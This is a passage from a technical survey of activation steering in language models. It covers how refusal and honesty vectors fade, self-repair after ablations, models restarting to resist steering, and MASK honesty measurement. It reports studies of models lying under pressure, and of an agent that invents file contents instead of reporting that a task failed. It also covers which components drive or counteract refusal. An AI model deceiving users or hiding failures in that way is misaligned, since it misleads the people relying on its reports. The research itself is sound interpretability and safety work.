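The 4% rate of benign refusals is less reliable than the layer comparison. If the sample contained 50 benign prompts, for example, 4% would be two refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%. The 93% at layer 8 is also not enough to determine which layer is best, since a layer that restores more refusals may also cause more unnecessary ones.

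### Strengthening refusal in the late layers

Kompella and Mahajan also used gradients to look for the components that produce the refusal. A gradient estimates how much a small change in a component's output would change the refusal score. They attribute the refusal to a group of experts in late layers, which they call the writer, and found that late attention, which they call the opposer, counteracts it. The model's tendency to refuse depends on the balance between the two, so a developer can try to increase it by strengthening the writer or weakening the opposer.

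| Intervention | Effect on refusal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction at every generation step | Restored in 65% of cases | 4% of benign prompts refused |
| Damp the late attention opposer | Effective | Low |
| Amplify the late expert writer | Limited by its side effects | Prohibitive |
| Edit the individual heads responsible | None | No benefit to set against it |

Damping the opposer and amplifying the writer can add the same amount to the refusal signal but affect the model differently. If the writer contributes 5 units and the opposer −4, halving the opposer's output and raising the writer's by 40% each add 2 units. But the experts also write information unrelated to refusal, and amplifying them scales all of it beyond the range that later layers were trained on. Damping moves the opposer's output towards zero, which may disrupt the model less. The gradient estimates describe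 only small changes, so they cannot predict the point at which amplification disrupts the model too much.

Similar opposition appears in other reasoning models. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The fall was larger in deeper layers. They traced the fall to a small set of attention heads, and removing 3% of the heads brought the rate of successful attacks below 10%. Before the removal, the rate had been 31–32% in two of these models on one set of direct harmful requests.

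Editing selected heads worked in those models but had no effect in Sarvam-30B. The number of heads edited may explain the difference. In a Llama model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31, and editing only a few heads could leave enough others to maintain the opposition. Self-repair could have the same result, and Yin and colleagues name it as a limitation of their own ablations.

### Which parts carry over to other models

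Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Using the gradient method, they again found a late expert writer and an attention opposer. The intervention strength did not carry over, so a developer would have to measure how much damping each model needs. The claim that refusal builds up during generation is based only on Sarvam-30B.

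Text-based experiments give that claim some outside support. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five separate chains of reasoning from each of four reasoning models for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each chain. If refusal were fixed before reasoning began, the choice of chain would not affect the answer. In all four models, answers from the same chain agreed with one another more than answers to the same prompt did in general.

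The point at which the reasoning settled whether the model would refuse varied between models. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts where the reasoning clearly determined the outcome and regenerated the rest of the response from successive points in the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, also a mixture-of-experts model, the outcome became fixed gradually. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled it. Given a request about identity theft, the Llama model almost always complied when its reasoning opened with it "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, but refused in all 15 attempts when the opening described someone asking it how to do it.

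Other choices may form before any reasoning appears. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any tokens. Steering along the direction used for prediction reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test.

Steering only during generation can even be useless. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered the 40-layer Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B to act more independently as an agent and measured how often it used tools without asking the user. The table gives the effect in standard deviations.

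| When the vector was active | Increase in independent tool use |
|---|---|
| While the model wrote | 0.02 |
| While the model read the prompt | 0.61 |
| Both | 1.01 |

Yap's result comes from 50 scenarios and concerns a trait other than refusal. Three quarters of the layers in the model Yap tested also use a recurrent mechanism instead of standard attention, which may carry an early decision forward differently. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding on refusal in Sarvam-30B, but a developer who applied Sarvam-30B's steering schedule to Yap's model would have steered at the wrong time.

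A developer choosing where to intervene therefore needs to test generation steps as well as layers. A developer who varies only the layer can reject a good one because the vector was applied at the wrong time, or was too weak to work when applied only once. Testing three steering schedules (at the last prompt token, throughout the prompt, and throughout the output) at every layer of a 19-layer model takes 57 runs for each strength. Each schedule needs its own range of strengths, and the developer needs to evaluate complete responses to both harmful and benign prompts.

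## Steering effects that fade in later layers

A steering vector added at layer 8 of a 32-layer model passes through more than twenty further layers before it can affect the next token. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens to such a vector on the way. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy or sad the story was so far. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations on the story text alone, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

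Adding the happiness vector at layer 8 raised the probe's reading there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings did not change. The effect of adding the harm direction once in Sarvam-30B faded similarly. When Bigelow and colleagues steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. Developers who steer for honesty also often use several layers, as the next section describes.

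This comparison does not hold total strength fixed, because steering at eight layers can add eight times as much as steering at one. Bigelow and colleagues do not report a test of layer 8 alone at eight times the strength. But extra strength alone would not explain why the effect lasted if every layer removed the same share of the shift. If each layer removed half, a shift of 1 at layer 8 would fall to 0.06 four layers later. Steering at all eight layers would build the shift up to about 2 by layer 14, but it would then fall to 0.12 after four more layers and almost nothing by the output. The effect instead survived the remaining 17 layers. Either the model removes a smaller share of large shifts, or later layers remove less, or layers 7 to 14 had already turned the shift into something that lasts. Steering at layer 14 alone would show whether later layers remove less.

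A single layer was enough when Bigelow and colleagues used difference-of-means vectors. These had a smaller maximum effect than probe vectors spread over several layers, but they also changed other emotions less. The way a probe learns its weights may explain why its vector failed at one layer. For two classes, the weights of a least-squares probe are roughly

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages and Σ describes how much activations vary in each direction. Suppose happy and sad stories differ by 4 units along one axis with a variance of 16, and by 1 unit along another with a variance of 0.25. The weights are then proportional to 4/16 = 0.25 and 1/0.25 = 4. Steering along them pushes almost entirely along the second axis, where the two kinds of story barely differ. The probes in this experiment included a penalty on large weights, which softens the problem.

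The failure at layer 8 is therefore evidence about probe vectors, but only weak evidence about single-layer steering in general. It also isn't a case of deferral, because the signal that faded was a vector the researchers had added, not information from the story.

### Dilution and cancellation

A shift can lose influence through dilution, even if no later layer counteracts it. Attention and MLPs divide the residual stream by its overall size before they read it, so a shift's influence depends on its share of the stream. The stream usually grows with depth because every layer adds to it. A shift of size 5 is 10% of a stream of size 50, but only 2.5% if the stream grows to 200 and the shift stays the same size. In cancellation, by contrast, the shift itself shrinks because later layers write its opposite.

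The table compares the two, assuming that the shift is perpendicular to the rest of the stream.

| Situation | Size of stream | Size of shift | Share | Cosine between steered and normal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after steering | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.9950 |
| Dilution | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.9997 |
| Cancellation | 50 | 1.25 | 2.5% | 0.9997 |

The absolute size of the shift can distinguish dilution from cancellation, but the share and the cosine can't, because they are the same in the last two rows.

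*Detecting the Disturbance* measured the recovery of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B after injecting vectors for concepts such as "origami" and "betrayal". The measurements included the cosine between the disturbed and normal states, the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of the difference onto the injected vector v:

projection = (disturbed state − normal state) · v / ‖v‖

The cosine returned towards 1 in later layers, but dilution alone could explain this, and the same is true of the change in the length ratio. The projection is more informative because it is not divided by the size of the stream. It would stay at its original value unless later layers responded by writing in the direction opposite to v. In the experiment it decayed roughly exponentially, which is good evidence that dilution is not the only cause of the fading.

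A falling projection onto the steering direction v doesn't prove that the model lost the information. Later layers could replace 5 units along v with 5 units along another direction that has the same effect on the output. The projection would fall to 0, but the length of the difference between the steered and unsteered states would remain 5. If later layers cancelled the shift instead, both would fall. A more direct test would hold the outputs of all later layers at their unsteered values while steering. Those layers could then dilute the shift but not cancel it, so any influence the shift regained would measure how much they had cancelled.

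Other results from the same experiments suggest that some of the shift does change form. The model saw five sentences, one of which had received an injection at layer 2, and had to say which one. Chance accuracy was 20%. Under the logit lens, the correct answer ranked first among the five in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The injected direction was fading while its effect on the answer grew. This part resembles deferral because the answer formed many layers after the injection, although the input was artificial.

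In a version with ten sentences, accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 but was no better than chance from layer 11 onwards. The paper attributes the failure of late injections partly to recovery, in which later layers cancel the injection, but a late injection passes through fewer layers that could do this. A better explanation is that too little computation remains after a late injection. Dilution may also contribute, because the researchers tested the same strengths at every layer, and the stream is larger at layer 20, so a given strength is a smaller share of it.

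### Shifts that change direction

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied how the shift produced by a steering vector changes direction through later layers. They used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a time, each at a different layer, to improve the maths performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then compared the states of the steered and unsteered models at every later layer.

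In Qwen, the shift caused by a steering vector was almost uniform across tokens one layer later, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average shift. This cosine declined with depth but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again near the output. The shift soon became nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained for those later layers, so an early vector doesn't work by turning into the vector that would have worked later. Yet vectors added anywhere before the last layer produced similar average shifts at the output, with cosines of at least 0.75 to one another.

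Most single-layer vectors improved accuracy. None did as well as steering at every layer when the model sampled its answers at random, but several did when it always chose the most likely token. A researcher who measured only the original direction in later layers could conclude that a working intervention had disappeared. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the direction measurements don't show how much any shift shrank.

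Training probably helps these vectors keep their effect through later layers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a vector according to the final answer, which favours directions that the remaining layers pass on, whereas a probe's training takes no account of those layers. Consistent with this, probe weights failed at one layer, difference of means worked at one layer, and trained vectors worked at most layers. But the tasks and models differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

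A steering vector added at the last layer has no later layers to pass through, yet in Qwen it closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models. It mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt without steering gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect lasts because the first word becomes part of the text that the model continues.

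### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

Later layers could cancel a steering vector through a mechanism that already operates in the unmodified model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what every other layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers pointed in slightly opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned.

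A cosine of −0.2 between the outputs of two adjacent layers means that the second partly opposes the first. If each layer writes a vector of length 10, the second removes 2 units of what the first wrote, and the rest of its output is perpendicular to the first vector. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine as low as −0.1. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Models learn it during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of its training but did by 21%.

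The researchers scaled the first layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size to test whether the second layer responds to it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the cosine became positive in some layers, particularly early ones, meaning the next layer wrote part of what was missing. The same response can therefore weaken an added vector and make up for a removed one.

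It does not weaken every direction equally. The researchers calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Along certain directions, the layer multiplies the change by a number λ and adds the result, so that

shift after the layer = (1 + λ) × shift before it

Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the values of λ for the main directions in the first layer's output clustered near −1 and near 0.5. A shift of 5 along one of these directions would become about 0 if λ were near −1 and about 7.5 if it were near 0.5. Where the layers did not oppose each other, most values were near 0, which would leave the shift at about 5. Two steering vectors of equal size applied at the same layer could therefore have very different effects.

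The experiments scaled the model's own contributions and did not add steering vectors, so the link to steering is only a suggestion. The correction began to weaken once the first layer's contribution exceeded about two or three times its normal size. The paper suggests that this could explain why some steering experiments need extreme strengths, such as ten times the highest natural value of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It also proposes steering along directions that the next layer doesn't correct, which would be a good test of whether the correction matters in practice.

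This mechanism can't be the only cause of fading. It acts between neighbouring layers, while the recovery in *Detecting the Disturbance* continued over many layers. It is also absent from GPT-2, the model in which researchers have studied self-repair most closely.

Opposition between layers also differs from deferral. If layer 13 removes part of what layer 12 wrote, a probe at layer 12 may detect a feature that the model is about to discard. In deferral, the probe misses a feature because the model has not computed it yet.

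### Self-repair after an ablation

Self-repair became known through ablations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews its history. Work on GPT-2 Small found backup attention heads that took over when researchers removed the main ones. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between layers in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Late MLPs in that model normally suppress the leading token. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to normalisation and part to neurons that normally oppose an earlier head but do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

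Repair through normalisation is the reverse of dilution. Ablating one contribution shortens the stream, so the remaining contributions are larger after normalisation. For example, two perpendicular contributions of lengths 3 and 4 give a stream of length 5, and dividing by that length scales the second contribution to 0.8. If a researcher ablates the first, the stream has length 4 and the second contribution is scaled to 1. This is an increase of a quarter, although no other component changed its output.

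Deferral can produce the same ablation result as self-repair. The invented model from earlier lies when its pressure is above 2. If its final pressure is normally 4, ablating the pressure direction at layer 12 could leave the final pressure at 3 in either of the two ways shown in the table.

| Explanation | Pressure at layer 12 before ablation | Added later in the normal run | Added later in the ablated run | Final pressure after ablation |
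|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-repair | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only a comparison with the normal run can distinguish a deferred cue from self-repair. Ablating at a later layer would deal with the deferred cue, but self-repair may require removing the backup as well.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to writing the correct name. Removing them reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The model had all the information it needed in both runs, so the compensation is self-repair rather than deferral.

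To find such backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablated every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads:

score = effect after removing the main heads − effect in the intact model

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The score identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the main heads.

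They then tested whether the backups preserve the answer by removing the main heads and holding the known backups at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't respond to the removal. The answer's score fell by another 0.57 logits. The backups were still detectable when the normalisation was fixed at its original values, and the AUROC rose to 0.983.

The evidence is weaker beyond this well-studied task. The score agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms in GPT-2, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, heads chosen by the score completed a circuit for repeating earlier text better than random heads did, but they beat the next most obvious candidates in only five.

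### How strong is an ablation?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that many components that seem to switch on after an ablation were already active before it. They gave four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured how components in later layers responded.

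They describe the change as a dose, λ (unrelated to the λ for layer responses above). At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between and carries no information about truth. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the opposite statement's value minus the current one, then setting the neuron to v gives

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

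Suppose the neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner. Then m = 5 and Δ = −2, so setting the neuron to zero for the true statement gives λ = −5. This ablation pushes the neuron far past its value for a false statement instead of just removing the signal for truth. Setting the neuron to its average over many statements comes closer to λ = 0, but λ still varies from pair to pair.

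For 68 of the 81 later components that they tested, the contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line between λ = −1 and 1:

contribution = a + γλ

Of these, 52 had a negative slope γ, so they pushed more strongly towards the correct verdict as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the component's input weights matched the main neuron's output. This suggests the response comes from fixed connections and needs no mechanism for detecting damage. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked.

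This account is compatible with most of what Gong and colleagues found. The backup heads in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as more of the main heads were ablated, as a negative slope would predict. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. Whether self-repair is therefore an artefact is partly a question of wording. The compensation is real, since preventing it damages the answer, but its apparent size depends on the dose, and "backup" may wrongly suggest a component that stays idle until something fails. The rule has been tested mainly on one-word verdicts, and Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might fit as well.

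Dose might also explain why ablating OLMo's refusal direction made the model refuse harmful requests more often. If harmful requests had an average value of −2 along that direction and harmless ones −6, setting the value to zero would move both kinds further towards the harmful side. That would increase refusals without any repair or deferral. Measuring the average value for each kind of request would be enough to check this explanation.

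### Steered models that return to the task

A steering effect can also fade during a response, even while the vector is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and added one feature's direction at a single layer for every generated token. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into attempts, with a new attempt beginning wherever the model explicitly restarted, and scored each one out of 100. The researchers set the steering strength so that the first attempt scored about 30.

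In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a steering vector pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second included an irrelevant reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. The measure misses any recovery that happens without an explicit restart, so the true recovery rates could be higher. Llama-3.3-70B also differs from the other models in more than size, so the results don't establish that larger models resist steering more.

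McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question or belongs to another. Ablating these features (setting them to zero) reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features of similar activity did not lower it. On 20 new prompts, ablating the 26 features reduced recovery by 30–45%. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recovery still occurs without them.

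Off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction, so the model can restart without detecting the steering. The active vector makes the correction harder. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, versus 2–3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, versus about 50% under steering.

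It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. In 447 episodes of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues used a separate relevance score to compare three ways of continuing under steering. Text written with no earlier answer scored 8.7, text that followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered run scored 30.4, and text that the model wrote after its own correction scored 54.5. The on-topic passage therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement. Some of the remaining gap may come from selection, because the paper defined these episodes as ones in which the correction had already succeeded, but did not screen the comparison passages in the same way.

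This recovery differs from self-repair within one pass through the layers because the model's own text provides new input. As with deferral to later generation steps, each new token could still attend to the question, since the vector changed only the generated tokens and left the question's stored states intact. Replacing those states with those from a different question just before a restart would show whether the recovery depends on them.

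Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed that it was drifting raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues did not test vectors for refusal or honesty, and a model may resist those less when they don't conflict with the task. But a developer who relies on such a vector should test it over long responses and with prompts that tell the model to correct itself, since a user can add that instruction without access to the activations.

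## Honesty steering at one layer and at many

Steering a model for honesty means making it say what it believes, which is different from making it accurate. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong, while a model that believes the capital is Canberra and says "Sydney" to please someone is lying. An experiment that only counts correct answers can't show whether a steering vector prevents lies or improves recall.

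Several methods steer for honesty at many layers at once, and some increase honesty more than steering at one layer does. Deferral could explain this if part of what makes a model lie reaches the answer position only after the single steered layer. But steering at more layers usually also adds more to the activations in total, and other experiments have made models far more honest by steering at one layer.

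### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, and neutral prompts ask for the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions check the belief indirectly. A judge model converts each reply into a value, and a program compares the values:

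lie: statement under pressure ≠ belief

inaccuracy: belief ≠ truth

In a sample of 150 examples, this procedure matched human labels 86.4% of the time. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). The score fell partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict.

A model can also evade the question, so every MASK result depends on how evasions are scored. One common score is the share of examples in which the model states its belief. Another is one minus the share in which it lies, which also counts evasions and missing beliefs in the model's favour. Ren and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B stated its belief in 18.8% of examples and lied in 23.5%, so it scores 18.8% on the first measure and 76.5% on the second.

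Earlier work mostly measured truthfulness. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others introduced inference-time intervention, which uses probes to find attention heads that separate true from false answers, then shifts the outputs of those heads while the model writes. This method already changed several layers, but only at the selected heads.

### A Gaussian schedule over depth

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steer the whole residual stream and vary the strength from layer to layer. They start with pairs of prompts, one designed to elicit honesty and the other dishonesty. At each layer, they subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one at the last token of each pair. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the axis along which these differences vary most, and use that axis as the layer's steering direction.

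This differs from a difference of means, sometimes greatly. Suppose three pairs give the differences (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Their mean is (4, 0), so honesty lies along the first axis. Standard PCA subtracts the mean first, so it returns the second axis, along which the pairs differ from one another. PCA without that subtraction returns the first axis. Góral and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

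The strength at each layer follows a bell curve:

strength = exp(−(layer − centre)² / (2 × width²))

They place the centre at half the model's depth, although their tuning also searched over other centres. They do not state the widths they used. The table gives the strengths for a 32-layer model, with the centre at layer 16 and two illustrative widths.

| Layer | Width 2 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|
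| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 or 18 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 12 or 20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 10 or 22 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 8 or 24 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Sum over all layers | 5.0 | 10.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best single-layer setting was layer 10 with strength 2. The strengths in a schedule of width 4 would sum to 10, five times as much. The combined vector would have a length of 10 if every layer's direction were the same, but only about 2.7 if the directions were all perpendicular. For the strengths to sum to 2, the width would have to be about 0.8, which effectively limits the steering to three layers.

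### Results on seven models

The experiment covered three Llama models, three Qwen models and one Mistral model, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. According to the abstract, the Gaussian schedule beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of the seven models, but according to the conclusion, it beat single-layer steering in only five. Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, from 20.8% without steering to 38.0%. The table shows three models for which the paper gives all three scores.

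| Model | No steering | One layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |

Mistral is the clear exception. The schedule improved its honesty, but steering at one layer raised its score by 21.8 points, more than the schedule achieved in any model. The drops in the two Qwen models are less informative. If the tests used the 1,000 public examples of MASK, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so single-layer steering may have had no effect there.

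These baselines are close to the share of replies in which Ren and colleagues found the same models stating their beliefs, so the scores probably measure that share. If so, the 17-point gain in Llama could come largely from answers that were previously evasive. More than half of Llama's replies were neither honest nor lies before steering, and a vector that made the model more direct would raise the score without preventing any lies.

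Góral and colleagues tuned the single layer and the schedule separately on a quarter of the benchmark, searching over layer and strength for the single layer and over centre and width for the schedule. They did not match the total strength of the two. The comparison is a fair test of which method works better in practice, but it doesn't show why. It is evidence against the simplest explanation, that more strength always helps, because tuning could have selected a greater strength at one layer if that had scored better. How strongly it counts against that explanation depends on the range of strengths searched.

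They did match total strength among schedules that all use many layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the Gaussian schedule beat schedules that divided the same total equally over all layers, at random, or equally within a band of neighbouring layers. They conclude that a smooth shape matters. The band comparison supports this only weakly, because they centred the band on the best single layer, which in Llama was layer 10, while the Gaussian schedule's default centre is layer 16. The two therefore probably differed in location as well as shape. A band centred on the same layer as the Gaussian would show whether the smooth edges matter.

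### Where a lie forms in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told the same Llama model to lie in one word about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. They focused on the fixed chat-template tokens between the end of the question and the answer position. Under the logit lens, late layers at the question mark favoured "Canberra". At one of the template tokens, late layers favoured false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model then answered "Melbourne".

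Huan and colleagues tested whether the template tokens contribute to the lie by switching off parts of the model and having a judge score how well it still lied on 200 prompts. Most tests covered five neighbouring layers at a time.

| What they switched off | Where lying suffered most |
|---|---|
| MLPs at the template tokens | Layers 1 to 15 |
| Attention from the template tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" | Around layer 10 |
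| Attention from the template tokens to the instruction to lie | Layers 11 to 12 |
| Attention output at the answer position | Around layer 13 |

The answer position can attend to the subject and the instruction from the first layer, but much of the information used for the lie seems to pass through the template tokens first and reach the answer position at around layer 13. This is deferral across positions, like the late arrival of the country in Agarwal's experiments. Removing the lie at layer 8 would be too early at the answer position but might work at the template tokens. The same sequence happened later in Qwen2.5-7B, roughly between layers 13 and 23.

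It is less clear that the template tokens compute the lie itself. When Huan and colleagues switched off the early MLPs there, the model often told the truth, but it would also do so if those tokens only passed on the instruction to lie and the ablation destroyed it. The same ablation had little effect on truthful answers, which the researchers take as evidence that the template tokens' role is specific to lying. But answering truthfully needs no special instruction. A better control would use a harmless instruction that also changes the answer, such as to name Australia's largest city instead of its capital. If the same ablation made the model go back to answering "Canberra", the template tokens would be handling unusual instructions in general.

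### Steering layers 10 to 15

For steering, Huan and colleagues built directions from 200 pairs of prompts, again with PCA. They steered at layers 10 to 15, although one of their analyses lists layers 10 to 14. They chose these layers partly because all 200 honest–dishonest differences there pointed the same way along the direction. This agreement also makes it unlikely that PCA had picked an irrelevant axis, as it does in the three-pair example.

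Steering raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% while the model was still instructed to lie. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. The effect seemed to grow after the last steered layer. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, the steered states had moved partway from lies towards truthful answers by layer 14, and they moved further in later layers. By contrast, the happiness vector that Bigelow and colleagues added at layer 8 faded.

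The side effects were moderate. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 61.3% to 59.7% at the strength that produced 60% honesty. In a simulated sales conversation, more honest agents generally sold less. Steering towards honesty gave a better trade-off between honesty and sales than changing the agent's persona did, across 20 personas from ruthless to customer-friendly. In one conversation about a bicycle helmet that can cause severe allergic reactions, the unsteered agent first reassured a customer with sensitive skin, while the steered agent mentioned the reactions in its first reply.

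The six steered layers include the ones where the template tokens read the instruction and where the answer position reads the template tokens. Huan and colleagues' ablations show at which layers this process occurs, and their steering shows that the six chosen layers are sufficient. Neither result shows that steering has to cover all six layers, or that it works because it covers the whole transfer. Huan and colleagues did not test a single layer at six times the strength, six layers elsewhere, or random directions at the same six layers.

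### Steering an agent at every layer

In both of those experiments, the prompt pushed the model to lie. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that deceives without being told to. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a download tool was broken or a file didn't exist. A deceptive agent might invent the file's contents instead of reporting the problem.

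They used a detector on the agent's activations, related to the deception probes in the next section, to flag runs that seemed likely to end in deception. It flagged 264 of 500 test runs. In the flagged runs, they added an honesty vector at the last token in every layer while the agent continued. Each layer had its own difference-of-means vector, averaged over types of task.

| Outcome without steering | Flagged runs | Honest when steered | Deceptive when steered | Invalid when steered |
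|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering corrected 56% of the deceptive runs and made 3% of them invalid. Over the whole test set, honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6%. The researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on this same test set, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on a new one. A stronger vector reduced deception further but produced more invalid runs.

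The 13 honest runs that became deceptive were 27% of the honest runs that the detector flagged. A vector for honesty should not have this effect. Changing an agent's activations at every layer may change what it does in ways that have little to do with honesty. If this disturbance alone also made 27% of the deceptive runs honest, it would account for about 58 of the 121 corrections. The real number could be much lower or higher, because the two rates need not be equal.

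To test how much of the effect comes from the honesty direction, Li and colleagues could add random vectors of the same lengths at the same layers in the same 264 runs, and count how many deceptive runs became honest. They report no such control, and no comparison with steering at a single layer. Their results show that a strong intervention at every layer can make an agent more honest, but not that every layer must be steered or that the honesty direction accounts for all of the effect.

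### Large gains from one layer

Two other experiments show how much steering at a single layer can improve honesty. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model a role in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and told it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. A judge scored its honesty out of 100. The model scored 24 without steering, and 93 when told to be truthful instead. Steering at layer 26 raised the score to as much as 77 while the model was still instructed to deflect.

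Their best method moves only those tokens that appear dishonest. If ρ is the token's position along the honesty direction v (scaled to length 1), the method compares ρ with a threshold m and moves the token to a target s:

new state = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h otherwise

With a threshold of 2 and a target of 5, the method moves a token at −1 up by 6 and leaves a token at 3 alone. Because it reads each token before steering it, deferral could harm it in the same way it could harm a probe. If the cue for a lie hasn't reached a token by layer 26, the token may look honest and the method will skip it. That doesn't seem to have mattered much in this experiment, because adding a fixed vector to every token scored 75, nearly the same as this method.

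The choice of which tokens to steer mattered far more. The table compares steering at all tokens with steering only at those the model generates. A third method reflects a token's position across the threshold instead of moving it to a fixed target.

| Method at layer 26 | All tokens | Generated tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 75 | 38 |
| Move to target | 77 | 42 |
| Reflect across threshold | 62 | 42 |

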